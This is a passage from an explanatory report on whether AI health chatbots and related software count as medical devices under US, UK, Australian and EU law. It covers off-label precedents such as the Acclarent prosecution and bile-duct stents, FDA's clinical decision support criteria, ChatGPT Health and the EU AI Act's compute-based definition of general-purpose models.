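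The First Circuit distinguished the Facteau prosecution from *Caronia*. In 1993 the Supreme Court had held that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent, for example to show that an attacker chose a victim because of race. Lipez reasoned that Acclarent's statements were likewise evidence of intent, alongside the pore size and the internal planning documents. The trial judge had also told jurors that they could not convict solely on truthful statements promoting a cleared device. *Caronia* also accepted that speech can be evidence of intended use, so the two decisions differ less than their outcomes suggest.

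The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supported the defendants, argues that the rules discriminate by content, viewpoint and speaker. The argument about speakers has merit, because an independent surgeon could freely say things about Stratus that would count against Acclarent's own sales staff if they said them. According to the court, the jury found that the government had not proved its theory of false or misleading labelling. The foundation goes further and says the jury found that nobody had made false or misleading statements.

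FDA has responded to the free-speech problem by listing kinds of communication that it does not intend to use "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use, if the company follows its recommendations. Under the January 2025 guidance, a company may send doctors published journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks or material from digital reference services about an unapproved use of its product, and may add a presentation of its own. The underlying studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must disclose what a doctor needs to judge their weaknesses. FDA is more wary of a company's own presentations than of published articles, because an independent publisher doesn't depend on sales of the product.

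Like the 2021 proviso, the guidance covers only authorised products and communications with health care providers, so it doesn't cover messages to consumers, including those about software sold to the public. It also isn't binding. Although the FDA calls the guidance final, its web page still described it in March 2026 as "not for current implementation", because the agency was waiting for the White House budget office to decide on the information that companies would have to collect.

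### Bile-duct stents in leg arteries

The stent case is a rare example of scope creep that researchers have measured. A biliary stent holds open a bile duct blocked by cancer. Doctors found that it could also hold open a narrowed artery, most often in the leg. This narrowing, called peripheral artery disease, can cause pain, skin ulcers and the loss of a limb, and treatments such as exercise do not help everyone.

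William Maisel and Jonathan Bridges found that these implants rose by about a fifth, from 227,145 in 2003 to 275,795 in 2006, according to their hospital's press release, *Study looks at off-label use of biliary stents* (Medical Xpress, 2008). Maisel says in the release that more than a million patients received the stents off-label over the four years, but elsewhere the release gives about a million stents. The second figure is safer, since some patients may have received more than one.

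Maisel and Bridges also examined reports of malfunctions and injuries in the FDA's public database. Off-label use accounted for 81% of 1,036 confirmed malfunctions and 88% of 561 adverse events, and 13 patients died. In many of the malfunctions, the stent came loose or opened too early, or its delivery catheter failed.

Between 2006 and 2008, FDA worked with manufacturers and doctors to reduce off-label use of these stents. Off-label use was involved in about 90% of device reports on the stents from 2001 to 2006, but in under 40% a decade later. Off-label placement accounted for 92% to 95% of reported serious injuries from 2005 to 2007. That share also fell, but it varied between 43% and 79% from 2008 to 2018.

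These are shares of reports, so they don't measure how often doctors used the stents off-label or how dangerous that was. If nine out of ten stents go into arteries, about nine out of ten injuries will happen there even if both uses are equally safe. The share can also fall because doctors report more problems with bile ducts. The decline was large enough that off-label use probably became less common, but these numbers don't show by how much.

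It is also unclear how much of the change came from enforcement. FDA's *Metal Expandable Biliary Stents* (2019) notes that the agency has since approved metal stents for specific cardiovascular uses, which gave doctors a lawful product for some of the same patients. The courts seem to have contributed less. MedTech Dive reports that in 2016 Abbott won a lawsuit in which a former sales representative accused it of marketing bile-duct stents for leg arteries and sought as much as $1 billion.

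### Looking past the proposed label

When a company applies for 510(k) clearance, FDA normally takes the intended use from the company's proposed labelling. Acclarent's two-step plan depended on this. Section 513(i)(1)(E) of the device statute provides an exception, which FDA describes as a two-part test. The exception applies only if the official in charge believes that people are reasonably likely to use the device for something the proposed labelling does not mention, and that this use could cause harm.

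Bile-duct stents met both parts. FDA expected doctors to place them in blood vessels, and the usual tests for bile-duct stents do not cover the ways a stent can fail in a blood vessel. An artery can narrow again around the stent, a stent placed across a joint can break, and years of movement can wear out the metal.

Even then, the exception does not let FDA simply reject the device. According to *FDA To Complete 510(k) Review Before Addressing Off-Label Use Concerns*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, FDA told its staff to finish the ordinary review before addressing concerns about off-label use. If the device passes, FDA can clear it with limitations. For the stents, the limitations cover how the labelling displays the product's name and what warnings it carries. The manufacturer also can't use the Special 510(k), a shorter review for changes to a company's own device, when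 it modifies the stent or its delivery system.

The limitations FDA began imposing on biliary stents in 1998 did not confine their use to bile ducts. In 2006, doctors were still placing more than a quarter of a million a year in blood vessels. This is not very surprising, because the law leaves the decision to the doctor, and a doctor with a patient in pain and no better stent might well use one despite a warning.

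The same exception would be awkward to apply to a general AI model. Suppose a developer sought clearance for a chatbot that summarises hospital letters. FDA could easily conclude that patients would also ask it about symptoms and doses, and that bad answers could hurt them. But a warning listing every likely harmful use would be very long, and users would learn little from one that said only "not for other medical purposes". The exception also applies only to devices submitted for clearance, so FDA could not use it for a model whose developer never applies.

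### Would the same methods work on a general AI model?

Enforcement against Stratus and the stents relied on their fixed designs, professionals who controlled access to them, sales records, injury reports and a small number of alternative uses. A general model lacks some of these, but its developer may have better records than any stent manufacturer.

Stratus had pores of a particular size, which a jury could compare with the label, but a general model has no equivalent feature. The abilities that let GPT-6.2 Astra explain a blood test also let it explain a lease, so the trained network is poor evidence that OpenAI intends either use. The product built around the model can be better evidence. For example, ChatGPT Health can draw on medical records, which is hard to explain unless the feature is meant for health questions. Internal documents might also show that a developer chose training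 data or tests with medicine in mind, and after *Facteau* a jury may consider such documents.

Without such evidence, the government would have to rely mainly on the developer's statements. If those statements are true and the product already has an authorised use, *Caronia* makes a criminal case difficult. The decision protects the developer less if the product has no authorised use, because courts have long allowed FDA to infer a medical purpose from a seller's claims.

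A model's design is also less fixed than a balloon's. A developer can update a closed model after a regulator has examined it, and anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro can retrain it for a purpose that its maker, Moonshot, never considered. A regulator can then learn little from the maker's intentions about the version a patient uses.

Surgeons decided whether to use Stratus on a patient. Their training helped them judge an unproven use, they could lose their licences if they judged badly, and FDA knew whom to warn. UpDoc patients keep some of this protection because they need a prescription. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a chest pain decides alone whether to act on the answer. Off-label use is permitted on the assumption that a professional makes that decision, so extending the same freedom to chatbots would leave the decision to consumers who lack a doctor's training.

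Sales records helped prosecutors because each of the ten counts concerned a particular shipment of Stratus. A subscription record for a general assistant reveals much less about use, since it looks the same whether the customer writes contracts or adjusts insulin doses. But the developer of a closed model can study users' conversations, whereas Acclarent had to rely on its sales staff and its surgeons to learn how people used Stratus. OpenAI, for example, could tell how many people asked ChatGPT about health and which part of the product they used.

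A regulator would need access to those records, and people could object to it reading private conversations about illness. Counts of conversations by subject might be enough for many purposes. The records may not exist for open models, because a hospital or a hobbyist can run Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers without telling Moonshot.

Injuries from AI are harder to trace than injuries from a stent. A stent that comes loose is still inside the patient, so doctors can find it and report the product by name. Someone who stays home instead of seeing a doctor because a chatbot reassured them may never connect a later illness with the conversation. The duty to report malfunctions also doesn't apply if the model is not a device. With stents, FDA had reports of harm but no reliable count of uses to compare them with. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can count conversations but seldom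 learns what happened to the person afterwards.

The stents also had very few plausible uses, which probably made the greatest difference. FDA could name the use it was worried about, list the tests a stent in an artery would need to pass, and approve other stents that had passed them, giving doctors a better option. With a general model, FDA would have to repeat that work for symptom checking, drug interactions, insulin doses, reading scans and every other medical question people ask, and people also use the model outside medicine.

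## When does AI health software become a medical device?

Health software usually becomes a medical device when it draws medical conclusions from a patient's information rather than only recording it. Regulators in the UK, the US and Australia all set the boundary near that point, though not in exactly the same place. General chatbots also draw such conclusions when someone asks what a symptom or a test result means. By late 2026 the FDA had not decided which chatbot functions, if any, are medical devices.

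### A note-taker and a wellness coach

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, discussed this boundary at a workshop on 5 February 2026. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency works through regulatory problems with the makers of real products. Delegates came from industry, medicine, academia, patient groups and the National Health Service (NHS). MHRA published their views in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, with a warning that the document is not an MHRA policy position.

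One of the products was TORTUS, which listens to a medical consultation, transcribes it, picks out the clinically relevant information and drafts notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the UK's lowest risk class. It is difficult to say when such a tool moves from documentation to helping the doctor decide. A note that lists a patient's cough and weight loss is documentation. If the software adds a likely cause that the doctor never mentioned, it has contributed to the diagnosis, and TORTUS would probably move to a higher class.

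Delegates also worried about errors that have nothing to do with diagnosis. A mistake about a patient's allergies could be far more serious than most other mistakes in a summary, and the danger grows as TORTUS connects more deeply to patients' electronic records. Doctors are supposed to check the notes, but they may stop if the notes are nearly always right. The delegates called this a "reliance bias paradox".

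The second product was Nu, an AI health coach from the online healthcare provider Numan. Numan offers Nu as a wellness tool rather than a medical device, but plans to let it explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought that using personal medical data in this way, or explicitly claiming to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, could bring Nu to the boundary between wellness tools and medical devices.

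The delegates proposed several markers of a medical purpose:

- Verbs in the maker's statement of purpose, such as "diagnose", "prescribe", "screen", "assess" and "estimate", and words for a condition, such as "disorder" or "abnormality".
- Outputs that tell users about a change of dose or treatment, or predict a risk linked to a condition.
- Use of an individual's medical data, as in Numan's plan.
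- Definitive wording, such as "You have this disease" instead of "You may have this disease".

The verbs are the least useful of these, since a running app also assesses and estimates things. The delegates accepted that context matters as well as individual words. For example, they said that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice but might count as medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

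Definitive wording is a poor marker too, because a developer can put "may" in front of every diagnosis without changing what the user learns. It also fits badly with existing British guidance. The MHRA explains in the same document that even an indicative diagnosis may count as "direct diagnosis" when the user is a lay person, and direct diagnosis affects a device's risk class. Delegates could not say whether telling someone they have low iron, rather than anaemia, would count.

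Personal data is a better marker, because a regulator doesn't have to interpret anyone's prose to check whether a product takes in blood results. It works for Nu, because Numan must decide to build the blood test feature. It works less well for a general chatbot, because users can paste their results into any conversation.

Delegates considered disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient when software gives definitive answers. They wanted a product's actual functions and risks to determine whether it is a device. This goes further than the wording of UK law, which starts from the maker's own documents. If a product diagnoses people but its maker consistently denies any medical purpose, the delegates' approach would treat it as a device, while the current wording might not.

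They also suggested that makers of borderline products publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how they stop it from acquiring medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce such a statement, because its device powers don't cover products that are not devices. Even so, a regulator could later compare the product with the statement.

### When is a scribe a device?

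Health authorities have given more definite answers about AI scribes, such as TORTUS, than about chatbots. In April 2025 guidance, NHS England said that software is probably not a medical device if it only turns speech into text for a clinician to check. It considered a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably to be a medical device, and told NHS organisations to buy products with at least Class I status.

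Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, sets a higher threshold. It does not treat an AI scribe as a medical device if the scribe only writes up what the doctor and patient said. The scribe becomes one if it analyses or interprets the conversation, for example by proposing a diagnosis or treatment that the doctor did not mention.

A scribe that writes faithful summaries may therefore be a device in England but not in Australia. The English position has some merit, because what a summary leaves out may matter to the patient. The Australian position is easier to apply, because an inspector can check the note against the recording for medical conclusions that nobody voiced. Both positions depend on the tool having a narrow, known task.

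### The American exemption for software that advises doctors

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which also created the wellness exclusion that WHOOP relied on, exempts clinical decision support software from device law if it meets four criteria. FDA revised its interpretation in January 2026. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explain the criteria with pairs of examples in which a small change turns exempt or tolerated software into a regulated device.

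| Criterion | What the software must do to stay exempt | What would make it a regulated device |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Avoid analysing medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Drafting a radiology report from the scan itself instead of the radiologist's findings |
| 2. Information | Work with medical information whose relevance accepted sources support | Adding genetic variants of unproven relevance to an estimate of heart risk |
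| 3. Recommendations | Support a health care professional's decision without directing it | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient to take |
| 4. Independent review | Let the professional check the basis of the recommendation | Predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |

The first criterion separates data that a doctor could read in a chart from data that needs processing. Software that uses blood pressure readings from a few separate appointments usually meets this criterion. Glucose readings taken by a sensor every 30 minutes form a pattern, so software that searches them for signs of low blood sugar is a device.

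Under the second criterion, medical information includes symptoms, certain test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and textbooks. FDA used to describe it as the kind of information people exchange in a clinical conversation. The agency now puts more weight on whether well-understood and accepted sources support the information's relevance to the patient's care.

The third criterion changed most in practice. FDA had read the word "recommendations" to mean that software should offer a list of options, which was awkward when only one option made sense. It still thinks a single, specific directive fails the criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. For example, software may now suggest one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent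 hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

The fourth criterion is meant to prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm and what data it used. The software should also show which facts about the patient bear on the recommendation and what remains unknown. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion because the doctor has no time to consider this information.

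This criterion will be the hardest for a large language model to meet. A doctor can read a guideline that the model cites, but the guideline shows only that the answer is defensible, not how the model reached it. Innolitics' *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) says the new treatment of summaries may allow more advanced language-model tools, but that it is unsettled whether they meet the fourth criterion. According to Covington, FDA does not address how chatbots for clinicians could qualify.

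Scribes may not need this exemption. According to Covington, FDA has previously signalled that software that helps with clinical documentation is administrative support, a separate category Congress also excluded. FDA has not made clear how much documentation software this covers, but a product like TORTUS could plausibly face lighter regulation in the US than in England.

### What the exemption leaves out

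Software for patients cannot qualify for the exemption, because the third criterion requires the software to be for health care professionals. In the 2017 and 2019 drafts of the guidance, FDA proposed not to enforce the device rules against certain decision support software for consumers. It dropped the proposal from the final version in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the official page for the guidance, adds only that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers.

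Software that gives patients medical information is a device only if it meets the statutory definition of one. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its advisory committee, FDA notes that some software falls outside the definition even though none of the exclusions covers it. A chatbot that fails the four criteria does not qualify for the exclusion they define, but FDA would still have to show that it has a medical purpose.

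The exemption relies on a doctor's judgement, as off-label use does. But it oddly puts companies that are honest about what they sell at a disadvantage. If a firm openly offers patients a diagnostic tool, the tool is a device and the firm must show that it works. A general chatbot will try to diagnose the same patient, but in practice nobody has required its developer to show that it works.

The delegates at the British workshop noticed that the same problem affects manufacturers. If a regulated product refuses questions outside its validated purpose, users may lose interest and ask a general model that will answer them. The delegates recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. A regulator probably couldn't require that without first deciding what counts as medical advice.

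### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is the clearest case of a health feature built into a general chatbot. In the version OpenAI announced in January 2026, users could connect their medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal. OpenAI's example questions included "How's my cholesterol trending?" Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not join the early trial.

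OpenAI had merged the feature into ordinary chats by the time it opened to US users in July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that early users had found it hard to keep health separate from the rest of their lives. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now use connected data on medications, lab results and recent visits in any conversation. Executives repeated the disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment.

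This change makes it harder to regulate the health feature by itself, because the same chat window may now handle a tax question and a blood test in one conversation. In *Snitem*, the EU Court of Justice could treat one module of a program as a device without treating the others as devices. A regulator might have done something similar with the January version of ChatGPT Health, which kept its own files and memories.

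Any reading of OpenAI's disclaimer also has to consider how people use the product. The company reported that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health in July, well above its January figure. Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data* cites an OpenAI report that gives more than 40 million a day and says health care accounts for over 5% of all messages. These figures come from the company and include wellness, so they mix serious questions with trivial ones.

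Surveys give a better idea of what people want to know. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| To find out what is causing symptoms | 25% |
| To learn about treatments | 22% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% |
| To understand lab results | 20% |
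| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% |
| At least one of the eight reasons in the survey | 34% |

The survey asked whether people ever do these things, so it doesn't show how often. A poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, compared with about 17% two years earlier. Pew's 25% figure matters most for the question of intended use, because looking for the cause of symptoms is an attempt at diagnosis. About three-quarters of the people who use chatbots for health have tried it.

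### Disclaimers that disappeared

A disclaimer on a company's website may never reach the person reading an answer. *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often the answers themselves included one. The researchers gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images, then searched the outputs for phrases warning that the model was not a substitute for professional advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

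The study counts warnings but doesn't measure whether they changed what anyone did, and people may well ignore a sentence that appears under every answer. Still, the result weakens a developer's position under the American test, because FDA is more likely to take OpenAI's statement of purpose seriously if the product behaves consistently with it.

Developers have since put more emphasis on telling users when to get help. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then on its free plan, had become better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for context and explaining uncertainty. An executive told reporters that in the company's own evaluations, its latest models correctly sent people to emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoided unnecessary referrals at about the same rate. Such advice is probably more useful to a patient than a standard warning. It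 is also harder to reconcile with the disclaimer, because deciding who needs emergency care is a triage nurse's job.

### The argument that ChatGPT Health is already a device

Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that FDA does not need new powers to regulate ChatGPT Health. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A product is a device if at least one of its functions is intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, even if its other functions are harmless.
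2. FDA may infer that intention from any relevant source, so a company's disclaimer does not settle it.
3. People will foreseeably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about, say, a lingering cough.
4. OpenAI knows that users routinely ask its chatbot about their health.
5. If nothing in the product stops people from seeking a diagnosis, the absence of limits is part of its design.
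6. ChatGPT Health is therefore intended for diagnosis, whatever OpenAI calls it.

The first two premises are sound. They follow from the statute and from FDA's rule on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4.

The third premise is true but isn't strong enough to support the essay's argument. A maker can foresee many uses that it doesn't intend and would rather people avoided. The exception that FDA used for bile-duct stents does depend on likely use, but it applies to products submitted for clearance, and OpenAI has not submitted ChatGPT Health.

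OpenAI's knowledge is better evidence because the company counts the conversations and publishes the totals, and the 2021 proviso doesn't protect it. But FDA would probably still need other evidence about the product that supported the same conclusion.

So the argument depends heavily on design, and the fifth premise seems the weakest of the six. The essay states it conditionally and reports no test of what ChatGPT Health refuses to do. A missing restriction is also poor evidence of purpose in a product that has few restrictions on any subject, just as a notebook isn't meant for writing prescriptions merely because its owner can write them in it. Law360 reported in 2025 that OpenAI's usage policy prohibits using its products for medical advice. The company could cite that rule as a limit, although in a policy document it is really another disclaimer.

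The essay could have made a stronger case from what OpenAI did build. The company connected the chatbot to hospital records, and by January it had worked with more than 260 physicians, who had commented on the model's outputs over 600,000 times. It also evaluates its models with HealthBench, a test that uses criteria written by doctors. OpenAI says the abilities it evaluates include explaining lab results and interpreting data from wearables. After *Facteau*, a jury could consider all of this. Unfortunately, the more carefully a developer tests a model on medical questions, the more evidence it creates of a medical purpose, so a competitor that tests carelessly would look more innocent than one that tests well.

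The essay's conclusion that FDA "should be obligated" to act is a view about policy, but existing law gives FDA wide discretion over enforcement. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review FDA's decision not to act. That case also involved an unapproved use, as prisoners wanted FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection.

### The reply that a general tool has no medical purpose

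Defenders of general chatbots also start from intended use but reach the opposite conclusion. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost any task involving language, and users choose whether to ask about a rash or a lease. Defenders argue that even if many users ask about their health, that doesn't make medical advice OpenAI's intended purpose. Innolitics bases the distinction on marketing, separating a chatbot that provides general information from a product sold to diagnose, treat or manage disease.

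The MHRA took a similar view in a March 2023 blog post. It thought that a language model developed only for general purposes was unlikely to be a device if its developer did not claim that people could use it for medicine, but that a model adapted for a medical purpose probably would be. In its 2025 briefing, the FDA likewise said that the foundation models inside some medical products "may not themselves be medical devices".

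The reply is convincing for the model and for a plain chatbot, but much less so for ChatGPT Health, which has its own name, its own connections to hospitals and a launch announcement about test results. OpenAI can hardly claim that users asked this product about health without being invited to. It has to argue more narrowly that helping someone understand a diagnosis or prepare for an appointment is different from making a diagnosis.

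That claim has some merit, since explaining what "LDL cholesterol" means is education. But in one conversation the user can ask what the number means, then whether it is dangerous, then whether to take a statin, and the model will usually try to help with each. Innolitics, whose consultants are otherwise relaxed about general chatbots, advises developers to constrain outputs because disclaimers alone are a weak control. For a wellness chatbot, it recommends firm refusals on doses, diagnosis and emergencies.

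A company also can't easily rely on "almost anything" as its product's purpose, because a product offered for every kind of question is offered for medical questions too. FDA has already refused to let the general purpose of "cutting soft tissue" cover eye surgery.

### A search engine and a textbook

A good argument about whether chatbots are medical devices should also give sensible results when applied to older sources of medical information. Few people think that a search engine or a medical textbook should need FDA clearance.

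| Product | Can the maker foresee self-diagnosis, and does it know of it? | Does the maker present it as medical? | Does it apply medical knowledge to one person's details? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical textbook | Yes | Yes | No, the reader does |
| Search engine that lists pages | Yes | No | Barely; it matches words |
| General chatbot | Yes | No | Yes, if the user supplies them |
| ChatGPT Health | Yes | Partly | Yes, from connected records |

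The case against ChatGPT Health proves too much if it relies on foreseeable use, known use and missing limits. Search companies have known for decades that people type in their symptoms, and they don't stop them. The publisher of a home medical guide knows why people buy it. Both would be making medical devices if those three facts were enough. (A printed book escapes on a technicality, because it hardly resembles the instruments and machines in the statutory definition. An electronic one has no such excuse.)

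The textbook is also a problem for the reply. A cardiology textbook is specialised, since its only subject is disease, yet FDA's policy on mobile apps lists electronic copies of medical textbooks, with ordinary text search, among the software that is not a device. So generality can't be what keeps a product outside device law.

With a textbook or a search engine, someone else has to apply the medical information to the patient. A textbook gives every reader the same account of heart failure, and the reader must decide whether it fits. A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote. The Petrie-Flom Center essay contrasts the website WebMD with ChatGPT Health, which tailors its answers to the user's records. Delegates made the same point about Numan's blood tests, and it is stronger than any of the essay's arguments about foreseeability.

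Personalisation explains the older cases well, but it is hard to apply to a general chatbot. ChatGPT gives general information when someone asks how statins work, and personal medical advice when the same person adds their age, cholesterol level and list of medicines. Device law classifies products and their functions before sale, but a chatbot's function can change with the user's next message. Search engines are also becoming harder to exempt, since several now put an AI-written answer above the list of pages.

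Personalisation alone would also be too broad a test. A calorie counter uses personal data, and so does a general suggestion to sleep more. In 2024 the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that turns users' readings into wellness advice. According to MedTech Dive, the company considered a premarket submission unnecessary. A workable rule would have to require both personal data and a medical conclusion, such as the name of a disease, a dose or a judgement that someone can safely stay at home.

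### What regulators have decided so far

FDA has settled more about software for doctors than about software for the public. A developer of a decision-support tool for clinicians can use the four criteria to judge fairly well whether the tool is a device, at least if it is not a chatbot. An insulin calculator for patients is clearly a device. There is no comparable answer for a chatbot that comments on blood tests for members of the public.

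On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views on how to evaluate and monitor such devices. The paper does not settle which functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue that will be critically important for many developers. FDA acknowledges that some or all of the generative AI functions now used in health care may be outside the focus of its oversight, but does not identify them.

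FDA's paper has no legal force. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA left open whether the approaches in the paper would fit within the agency's existing statutory powers. Comments were due by 19 October. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the agency not to use "device" for tools outside the statutory definition. That is legally correct, but it doesn't settle which tools are outside the definition. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported in November that the agency had received hundreds of comments and still planned to develop a policy.

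FDA may take a while to act. Covington points to the agency's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019 and led to key guidance only years later. FDA may revise its policy on mobile apps sooner, since it planned to do so in the 2026 fiscal year. A revision could clarify the boundary between symptom checkers, some of which FDA tolerates, and decision support for patients, which it regulates.

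FDA's authorisations currently offer little guidance either. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. The agency presumably does not count UpDoc's software as enabled by generative AI, because a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Some products are moving towards authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) mentions a patient-facing application from RecovryAI that received breakthrough designation in March, which speeds up FDA's review but does not permit sale.

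Companies have responded to the uncertainty by avoiding products that FDA might regulate. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises on devices, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. This is prudent for a small firm, but it also means that the products designed and tested for a particular medical job are waiting for FDA while hundreds of millions of people put their questions to general chatbots.

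A court may have to consider this question before FDA does. In July, a Florida man sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment in 2025 for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. He wants damages and an order stopping ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe, according to Fierce Healthcare. ChatGPT Health did not exist when he was injured, so the advice must have come from the general chatbot.

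## How do current laws define general-purpose AI?

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model by the breadth of its capabilities but doesn't say how to measure breadth. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, therefore looks first at how much computation went into training a model and whether the model can produce language or turn text into images or video, since these are easier to check. California also uses a compute threshold. Many other governments define only generative AI, by listing the kinds of content it produces.

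A developer whose model counts as general-purpose under EU law must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

### The words of Article 3(63)

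Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines general-purpose AI models, not the products that companies build on them. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

Some parts of the definition are easy to check. A developer's records show whether a model is still a prototype. The method of release doesn't matter, so a model that people download is treated the same as one they use through a website. The article introduces self-supervised training on a large amount of data with the words "including where", which makes it an example rather than a condition.

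Anyone can also check whether a model fits into a variety of products, but this test excludes very few models. Even a narrow transcription model can go into phones, call-centre software and medical scribes.

"Competently" is partly testable. An evaluator can set a model a task and score the result, but the Act contains no pass mark. It is also unclear whether the model should be compared with a trained professional, an ordinary person or another model. The word does at least exclude the rudimentary autocomplete program that Uuk and colleagues imagined.

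Applying the Act's phrase "wide range of distinct tasks" requires counting tasks, which means deciding where one ends and the next begins. "Significant generality" is even harder to apply. If generality just means being able to do many tasks, the phrase is redundant, and the Act doesn't indicate what else it could mean.

The parts of the Article 3(63) definition that anyone can check do little to separate general models from narrow ones, and the article states no test for the parts that would. Unlike the law in *Facteau*, it doesn't specify what anyone would have to prove.

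The EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, clarify the definition a little. Recital 97 says the definition should be clear for legal certainty and bases it on "key functional characteristics", chiefly generality and the range of tasks. Recital 98 gives the only numerical threshold, saying that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. This doesn't mean that smaller models are narrow. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

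### The Commission's compute line

The Commission had to turn this into something a company could apply. In July 2025 it published the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which concede that a precise list of the necessary capabilities and tasks is "not feasible". They offer an indicative criterion with two parts:

- Training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP).
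- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can generate images or video from text.

The first part extends recital 98. Training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The second part is based on the idea that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason to a greater extent than any other kind of output. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce so many different pictures.

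The Commission acknowledges that the criterion can misclassify models in both directions. A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it lacks significant generality, and a model that misses it is general-purpose if it has the breadth that Article 3(63) requires. For example, the Commission counts a language model trained on a broad range of text with 10²⁴ FLOP as general-purpose. A model trained with the same compute that only transcribes speech also meets the criterion, because it outputs text, but the Commission excludes it because transcription is a narrow set of tasks. For the same reason, it excludes models that only read text aloud or write songs. One of the few hints about what "competently" means is that the Commission also excludes a sound-effects model that can produce speech, but whose speech loses consistency within a short conversation.

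The guidelines call such cases exceptional, but six of their nine examples of excluded models are of this kind. The guidelines describe two of the six, a model that sharpens images and one that fills in missing parts of images, as meeting the criterion. This looks like a mistake, since neither model needs to produce language or make a picture from a text description.

The European Commission's April 2025 draft had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold after re-examining its reference models. Those below 10²³ FLOP came from universities and research non-profits, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. That may be a sensible reason to reduce paperwork for academics, but it has little to do with generality, because a model trained by a university isn't narrower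 than a company's model of the same size.

The technology news site The Stack reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the new compute threshold and another 126 that might be. The second number is large because outsiders often have to guess a model's compute from what its developer discloses. The criterion is practical for developers, who have the records, but much less so for customers or competitors.

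The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They appear not to have been revised as of July 2026. The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from the end of July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* includes a list running to July 2026 that gives only the original date for the guidelines.

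### Estimating a model's compute

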